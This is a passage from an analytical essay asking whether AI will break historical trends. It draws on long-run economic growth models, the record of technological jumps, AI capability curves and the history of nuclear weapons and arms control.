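Hours of use measure economic output reasonably well but risk poorly, because one consultation can lead to a disastrous decision. Informal use also weakens the claim that slow adoption keeps people safe. A hospital's careful purchasing rules do not protect a patient whose doctor already relies on a chatbot. Most of the examples, however, concern advice, and the doctor remains responsible for the treatment. Similarly, lawyers who cited cases invented by AI had to admit it publicly. People who bypass an institution to adopt a tool can still have to answer to that institution for the results.

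### What both camps signed

In July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

The central agreement concerns what the statement calls strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology, because people whose tasks it takes over can usually switch to other tasks. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, both agree that events will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that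 their framework would then have failed.

They disagree about how likely that is. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think nobody can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the world. The *AI 2027* signatories expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself this way.

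The two sides nevertheless agreed on a list of policies:

- Nobody should let current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on their own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models during and after training.
- The law should give whistleblowers stronger protection.
- Governments should hire technical experts and watch for any company that is automating its AI research in secret.

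Legislatures and regulators could do all of this through their normal procedures. The agreement therefore supports early reform, but the camps still disagree about whether such reforms would be enough after strong AGI.

One shared forecast has already failed. The signatories expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet AI systems were making major mathematical discoveries in 2026. This doesn't show which camp is right, because mathematics doesn't require factories, patients or permits. But it is a reason to trust forecasts of slow progress less, even when people with opposing views share them.

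### More code, few more releases

Software developers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work is a good test of whether rapid adoption leads to rapid results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same period would have been misleading, because many of those non-users were probably using AI privately.

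Developers made about 40% more commits (recorded sets of code changes) with tools that complete a line of code. They made 140% more once they also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% more with agents that work alone. The effect on finished products was much smaller.

| Measure | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
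| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and zero would mean not at all. Suppose, with invented weights, that a release depends equally on code (C) and human review (H), both starting at 1:

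Output = (½C<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling the code without increasing review raises output by 21%. A million times as much code raises it by only 26%, because the amount of review still limits output. The gains from electric motors were limited in a similar way while factories kept their machines in rows under the old shafts.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, though by very different amounts. Total use of new apps in their first three months, however, has not grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, but the data cannot show which.

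This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of economic effects so far. Even in an occupation that took up AI early and eagerly, most of the extra activity has not reached customers. The study is weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends on what happens inside AI laboratories. It leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and AI researchers can benefit from better code without releasing it in an app store. The limit also depends on people continuing to review code. If AI could review code reliably too, H would rise along with C, and output could grow much faster without any change in the number of programmers.

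## Does the record of growth and invention show breaks?

The software figures cover a few years of work in one occupation. To study whether technology has ever changed the pace of history as a whole, economists use estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back thousands of years. Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early estimates are little more than population figures multiplied by a minimum income. By any interpretation, growth is far faster now than in ancient times, but economists disagree about whether it rose in a few steps, along one accelerating curve, or only once.

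### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Each new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one. Hanson first fitted the data with a sum of the modes. He prefers a second version, in which neighbouring modes can also support or displace each other, so some transitions are sharp and others gradual.

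| Growth mode | Doubling time if modes simply add up | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| An unnamed mode, from about 1730 | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging one, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If a new mode brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. To guess when that might happen, Hanson counted the doublings of output under each mode. Industry had already produced more doublings than farming or foraging did, so by that measure the next mode was already overdue in 2000. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

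Hanson's account of the past is more persuasive than his forecast, which rests on two past transitions and a third borrowed from the growth of animal brains. The forecast also depends heavily on how the growth modes combine. If they simply add up, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The preferred version includes an industrial mode that nobody has yet observed. In that mode, output doubles every 6.3 years, growing nearly 12% a year, whereas world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. When Hanson tested both versions on data that stopped in 1900, simple addition predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

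### One accelerating curve

Growth could also have accelerated all along, without separate modes. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the date partly as a joke, and it has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Growth in output has slowed much less, so later researchers have applied the same equation to that:

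dY/dt = aY<sup>1+b</sup>

Here Y is output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY<sup>b</sup>. The growth rate is constant if b is zero and rises as the economy gets bigger if b is positive.

Each 1% rise in output raises the growth rate, g, by b%, so dg/dt = bg² and 1/g falls by b every year. If growth starts at 2% a year (g = 0.02) and b is 0.5, then 1/g starts at 50, falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after 100 years, when growth and output become infinite. In general, growth becomes infinite after 1/(b × the initial growth rate) years.

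| Year | Growth rate | Output on the accelerating curve | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many fit into a century.

Economists have reason to expect b to be positive, because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives the example of a generation that doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, triples everything and raises output ninefold. Economists avoid this result in standard growth models by assuming that technology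 improves at a fixed rate, whatever a society spends on it.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to the equation and fits it to output since 10,000 BCE. He estimates that 4 million people then produced $1.6 billion a year, or $400 each. He puts b at 0.55. Actual history stays mostly in the middle fifth of the model's simulated histories. In simulations that start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

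The model can also test for breaks. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and actual output in both years was above the 90th percentile. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, so even the leading statistical case that growth follows a single curve includes a break in the growth rate.

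Since 1990 growth has been lower than the model predicts. A rough calculation that ignores the random shocks and sets b at 0.55 gives growth of about 6.5% a year for an economy 28 years from infinite output. World output grew by an average of about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

### Why an infinite answer means the model fails

Output cannot be infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy before the date it gives. Roodman suggests several reasons it might fail. It treats every invention as spreading across the world instantly, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. With delays like this, predicted output would be enormous but finite. The equation also leaves out energy and natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that growth uses up, simulated output rose steeply and then collapsed. Finally, the equation assumes that people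 keep investing in the same way however drastically their circumstances change.

None of this shows when the failure would come. Growth might level off at 3%, or it might rise to 30% first. Ship size is a small precedent. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed an accelerating curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Brunel's *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before that date and lost money for years, and ship size then stalled.

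### Garfinkel's critique

Both Hanson and Roodman rely on ancient figures that nobody measured. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the population estimates behind economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 study of accelerating growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence of steady acceleration before modern times. A single change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does.

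The evidence that growth sped up can depend heavily on one guess, the figure for the year 1. In the online discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano, who leans towards continuous acceleration, supposed that the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the world only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much more believable. A historical database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for the year 1.

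Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising all the early figures together, then lowering them all together, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date at which his model reaches infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a consistent bias would matter little, but it does not answer Garfinkel, because an error in a single century could create or hide an acceleration. Some of the data also rest on Roodman's assumption that, before 1500, income per person mostly rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling slightly during the century of the Black Death, when survivors in Europe probably grew richer.

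In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman fairly objects that Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (b = 1), although any b above zero implies infinite output in finite time. Garfinkel's own calculation for population before 1700 gave a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady growth (b = 0) and nearly reaches Roodman's estimate, so the data are barely enough to distinguish the two.

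Garfinkel finds a one-off change plausible because farming societies differed from industrial ones in many ways. Farming societies drew nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods and news no faster than wind or horses, and got almost no growth from organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all shift together. He added that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better. Both objections are reasonable, but neither makes up for the missing data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which is about as much as the ancient figures can support.

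A third group of economists doubts that growth is exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than steady percentage growth. On this account, history contains several breaks, but growth slows in percentage terms between them.

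A smooth record of growth can therefore support a more dramatic forecast than a record with a break. Roodman's smooth curve leads to the most extreme forecast, while a single break around 1800 gives no reason to expect another. Hanson's steps lead to a forecast close to Roodman's. Roodman observes that if every new mode of growth is a hundred times faster than the last, a series of them could arrive within days, and output would again head for infinity.

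### How fast was the Industrial Revolution?

The records are much better for Britain after 1700, but historians still disagree about how fast its economy grew. The standard estimates of the 1960s, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, put growth in income per person at about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cut this to about 0.5%. Crafts and Knick Harley argued that earlier scholars had given too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry. In an invented example, cotton output grows by 8% a year and the rest of industry by 1%. If cotton counts for 30% of industry, total output grows by 3.1% a year. If it counts for 10%, the total grows by 1.7%. Most British workers were still in trades such as farming, building and domestic service, which machines had barely changed.

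Other historians accepted lower figures and still saw a revolution. David Landes thought national averages missed the essential change, which was that machines replaced human skill and steam replaced muscle. Joel Mokyr has stressed that a new sector must start small. If modern industry makes up 10% of an economy and grows by 4% a year while the rest grows by 1%, total growth is 1.3% at first. Modern industry takes about 75 years to reach half of the economy, and total growth is then 2.5%. Total growth would rise slowly and smoothly even though modern industry had grown four times as fast as the rest of the economy from the start.

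In a 2014 survey, Gregory Clark judged that growth in economic efficiency rose from close to zero to about 1% a year within roughly fifty years of 1800. The economic historian Brad DeLong goes further in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). Like Farrell and Shalizi, he places the technological singularity in the long nineteenth century.

Crafts and Harley's figures are good evidence against a sudden jump in British growth, but not against the lasting change in the growth rate that Clark describes. It is less certain whether that change departed from the long-run trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) graphs world output against doubling time and places the change almost exactly on the trend line. But AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude, and Roodman's more careful test suggests that the change did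 depart from the trend.

### Jumps in particular technologies

Single inventions leave clearer records than whole economies. AI Impacts studied discontinuous progress by asking for suggestions of inventions that looked abrupt and searching for others. It then looked for measures with enough history to define a trend, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of them contained at least one jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a jump equal to a century or more.

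Many of these jumps came from patchy data. Only ten events jumped at least a century ahead of a trend clear enough for the researchers to trust. Grace lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor in 1987.

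Atlantic crossings illustrate the method. In 1909 the fastest liners averaged about 26 knots, and AI Impacts' result suggests that their record had been rising by a little over 0.2 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at 106 knots. At the liners' earlier rate of improvement, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. It took ten, so the flight was about 350 years ahead of the trend.

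The jump in the Atlantic speed record came from gradual progress in the range and speed of aircraft. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already reach 30 miles an hour, about the speed of the fastest liner in 1909, and aircraft kept getting faster. But they could not compete for the record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Something similar could happen with AI if systems improve steadily but become useful for a job only once they can do all of it.

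The assumed curve matters even more for nuclear weapons than for the *Great Eastern*. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from 0.5 to 2. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500. On these rounded figures, that jump equaled between 5,000 and 6,000 years of progress if explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year, somewhat below AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. It equaled 3 million years if they had been gaining a constant amount each year.

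Whether an invention looks like a break also depends on what is measured. Before the telegraph cable of 1858, messages took over a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. AI Impacts counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable, which failed after about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

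Some of the jumps began a period of faster progress. The temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Other jumps were followed by long periods of little progress. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Even in this favourable sample, large and clear jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend. Famous inventions often caused no such jump. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years in the decline of American deaths from syphilis. The researchers also judged by eye which trends were clear, and they expect their data to contain many small errors. The study is good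 evidence that large jumps are possible but uncommon, though it can't be used to estimate the odds of one in AI.

### AI's own curves

The record for AI is far shorter. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 174. This beat the previous record of 169 and was ahead of the trend. But five points equal only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so by AI Impacts' method the jump was at most about four months.

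The method suits AI badly, though, because when progress is already fast, an important advance may equal only a few months of progress at the existing rate. A single model would have to gain more than 140 points to count as a ten-year jump.

A change in the rate of progress is a more likely kind of break, and there is some evidence of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models on its own code. From these figures, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead. The result is striking, but it covers less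 than a year at one company and one kind of text. A given fall in loss also need not bring an equal gain in what a model can do.

World output has not risen as steeply as the AI curves. It has grown by about 3% in most recent years, slower than the average from 2000 to 2019. Both trends can be true if AI is still a small part of production, as machine industry once was, or if human work limits what AI adds, as review limits software releases.

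Better evidence about the distant past would help decide between the readings. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to estimate ancient populations, and Roodman was impressed by studies suggesting that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. If more reliable dates confirmed long periods of steady growth between accelerations, Hanson's modes would look more plausible than a single curve.

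The most useful figure to track would be the output of the part of the economy that AI runs with little human help. Suppose this part doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. When it makes up 1% of the world economy, it adds only about one percentage point to growth, which could easily be mistaken for a good year. About three and a half years later it makes up 10%, and the world economy is growing by nearly 13% a year. If the AI-run part slows well before then, a one-off Industrial Revolution or Philippon's equal yearly gains would be the better guide. World growth that stayed above 5% a year, roughly the pace of the 1950s and 1960s, would be strong evidence against both, while every further decade at 3% is evidence against Roodman's curve.

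## Did nuclear weapons change how states compete?

Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power, and they are also the best-documented test of whether a technology can change how states behave. Well-informed people at the time declared a break with the past, identified the pattern of state behavior that would end, and called for new institutions.

### Early claims of a break

In a telegram of May 1946, Albert Einstein wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". That year the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that armed forces, which had existed chiefly to win wars, now had to avert them. A bigger fleet had usually beaten a smaller one, but if 2,000 bombs could destroy either country's economy, a country with 6,000 would gain little over a rival with 2,000. Brodie therefore expected an end to the pattern behind the dreadnought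 race, in which the side with more of the decisive weapon was safer.

John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, went further in "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State" (1957). Gunpowder had made castles and city walls useless, and larger states with fortified borders had replaced them. People accepted the authority of such a state because it protected them behind what Herz called a hard shell. Bombers and missiles could now pass over the shell, so Herz expected the territorial state to become obsolete, as castles had.

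Herz withdrew the forecast in 1968. Former colonies were eagerly becoming territorial states, and the nuclear powers were so wary of escalation that they hesitated to use force across borders. He had been right about what missiles could do, but he had not expected governments to be so cautious with them.

### The nuclear revolution

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). His argument starts from secure retaliation, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still strike back. Suppose state A attacks first and destroys 90% of state B's 1,000 warheads. B still has 100, enough to ruin A's largest cities. Another 1,000 warheads would not help A unless it could locate B's remaining 100.

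Jervis concluded that states with secure retaliation should not fight major wars against one another, and that crises between them should be rare. A lead in warheads should have little effect on who wins a dispute. The security dilemma should also ease, because missiles hidden in submarines protect their owner without threatening the other side's submarines. Racing for more weapons or struggling over distant territory for the sake of safety would therefore be pointless. Caitlin Talmadge, in an introduction for H-Diplo, an online forum for historians of diplomacy, describes this as the standard view among international relations scholars for decades.

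In the 1960s, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet targets would kill about 30% of the population and destroy about three-quarters of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would have added only about one percentage point to the industrial damage. Yet in 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 warheads.

### Why the arms race continued

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. The superpowers also competed for bases and allies and backed opposing sides in wars from Korea to Angola. If secure retaliation makes such competition pointless, its long duration needs an explanation.

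Keir Lieber and Daryl Press answer in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that governments had good reasons to compete. Nobody knew how much damage would deter a determined enemy. Governments also had to worry about conventional invasion, and a threat to use nuclear weapons against an invading army is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Most importantly, a secure force might not stay secure, because the other side was working on counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can use them.

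Lieber and Press had earlier estimated that one American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about eight at the 2017 rate.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) examines the later Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, and so appeared to accept that each would remain vulnerable. But American officials later invested in more accurate missiles and in tracking Soviet submarines. Green argues that leaders on both sides doubted the nuclear stalemate would last, and that Americans used arms control to steer the arms race towards advanced technology, where they were ahead. Thomas Mahnken's introduction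 to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's work is titled "The Gap Between Theory and Practice".

Jervis had already offered one defence of the theory in the 1980s, when he called American nuclear strategy illogical. On this view, the arms race shows that governments misunderstood their situation. But this defence limits the theory to how sensible governments would act, so it can't also be used to predict what real governments will do.

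A better reply is that the extra weapons did not necessarily bring much advantage. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a *Journal of Strategic Studies* review of Lieber and Press's book of the same name, argues that nuclear weapons differ from others because they can end civilisation and both sides share the risk. Even if only eight missile silos survived an attack, they could destroy eight or more cities. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but President Kennedy still secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that a large lead did not make Kennedy confident of winning a war, though it does not prove that superiority was worthless, since some historians think the American lead helped make Khrushchev back down.

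Lieber, Press and Green are therefore more convincing about arms racing, which continued much as it had before 1914. Their evidence does less to undermine Brodie's claim about averting war. In Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war, a great war decides who leads when power shifts. The Soviet Union departed from that pattern by losing its empire and then breaking up in 1991 without fighting the United States.

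### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government proposed an unusual international institution to control nuclear weapons. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting nuclear material to bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the committee wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large head start in building bombs if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages.

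The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to a UN commission in June, telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had made it much harder for Moscow to accept:

- The great powers would lose their veto in the UN Security Council on atomic matters.
- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
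- The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

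The order of the plan's steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supplies. The plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Inspections raised a similar difficulty, because any scheme thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital to Soviet security.

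Neither government wanted control badly enough to overcome this. Stalin was already committed to building a Soviet bomb, and many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to keep it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

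Vanity and confusion also contributed to the plan's failure. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier committee. He made the veto his central issue, though if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think saving it would have required radically different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945.

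Their judgement about 1946 is convincing, though it rests on one case and limited Soviet sources. The episode also suggests that governments sometimes seriously consider giving up a decisive weapon. The United States, the only country with the bomb, made international control its official policy, even if by mid-1946 its leaders were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### Inspectors and a treaty

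Governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which could inspect nuclear plants but did not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the agency much more to do. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire one and accepted inspections, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

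In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were at most seven by 1975, counting India, which had tested a device it called peaceful, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

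Kennedy was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his figures and the real ones does not necessarily mean he was wrong. The gap is also poor evidence of how much the treaty achieved, because some states had other reasons not to build weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Iraq, a treaty member, hid a weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, another member, because they did not trust the treaty to keep it from building a weapon.

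Inspections probably help most where neighbours would prefer not to build a bomb but fear that someone else will. In the arms-race game of states A and B, a credible inspector would make A less afraid that B is armed and hostile, without changing what either state wants. A government determined to have the bomb is harder to stop, and in such cases the agency has depended on powerful states to act on what it finds.

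### False alarms

On 27 October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its captain had lost contact with Moscow and reportedly wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is said to have calmed him, though witnesses disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

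The 1979 false alarm is fairly good evidence that the institutions worked, since a second set of instruments caught the error. The other two incidents are more worrying because so much seems to have depended on who was on duty. But nobody knows whether other officers would have acted differently, or whether their superiors would have stopped them.

Two rivals have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and the fact that they have avoided nuclear war is weak evidence of safety. If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, the chance of avoiding one for these 77 years would be as follows.

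| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes a risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but it is easily consistent with a risk of 1%. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be about 63%.

### After New START

In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow with the deep cuts in their nuclear stockpiles since the Cold War. The last of these, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left both arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

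Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The American case for letting the treaty lapse was that it covered only one rival. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when several threatened the United States, RFE/RL reported.

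China has consistently refused to negotiate nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls this useful but badly insufficient. The three governments had already made the same declaration with Britain and France in 2022, and the five have held formal talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

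A freeze on nuclear forces would require China to accept permanent inferiority. Japanese officers resented their naval ratio for a similar reason. Equal limits would require the United States and Russia either to make deep cuts or to let China catch up. American and Soviet negotiators could avoid this problem because their forces were roughly equal by the 1970s.

### The long peace as a statistic

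The great powers have fought no war on the scale of the world wars since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker placed this "long peace" within a much longer decline in violence. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether such a peace could have arisen by chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes his method, which uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

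Clauset's starting point is a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, in which the rules that produce wars never change. The chance that a war will begin is the same every year, and on average one has begun every 1.91 years. The sizes of wars follow a power law. For wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths (x), Clauset estimates that

Pr(x) ∝ x<sup>−1.53</sup>

The share of wars that kill at least x people falls in proportion to x<sup>−0.53</sup>, so wars above a threshold ten times as high are about 30% as common. With this distribution, long quiet periods and sudden enormous wars both occur without any change in the underlying causes.

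To test whether the long peace could be due to chance, Clauset repeatedly simulated the history of wars, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
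| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. If large wars continued at their post-war rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the peace by the usual 5% standard. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten that time.

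The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the record. Brodie said in advance which period should be different, so the relevant chance is for one particular 64-year period. At the average rate, about 34 wars would begin in that time. If each has a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large wars is about 11%. That is not strong evidence of a change, but it is much more suggestive than 62%.

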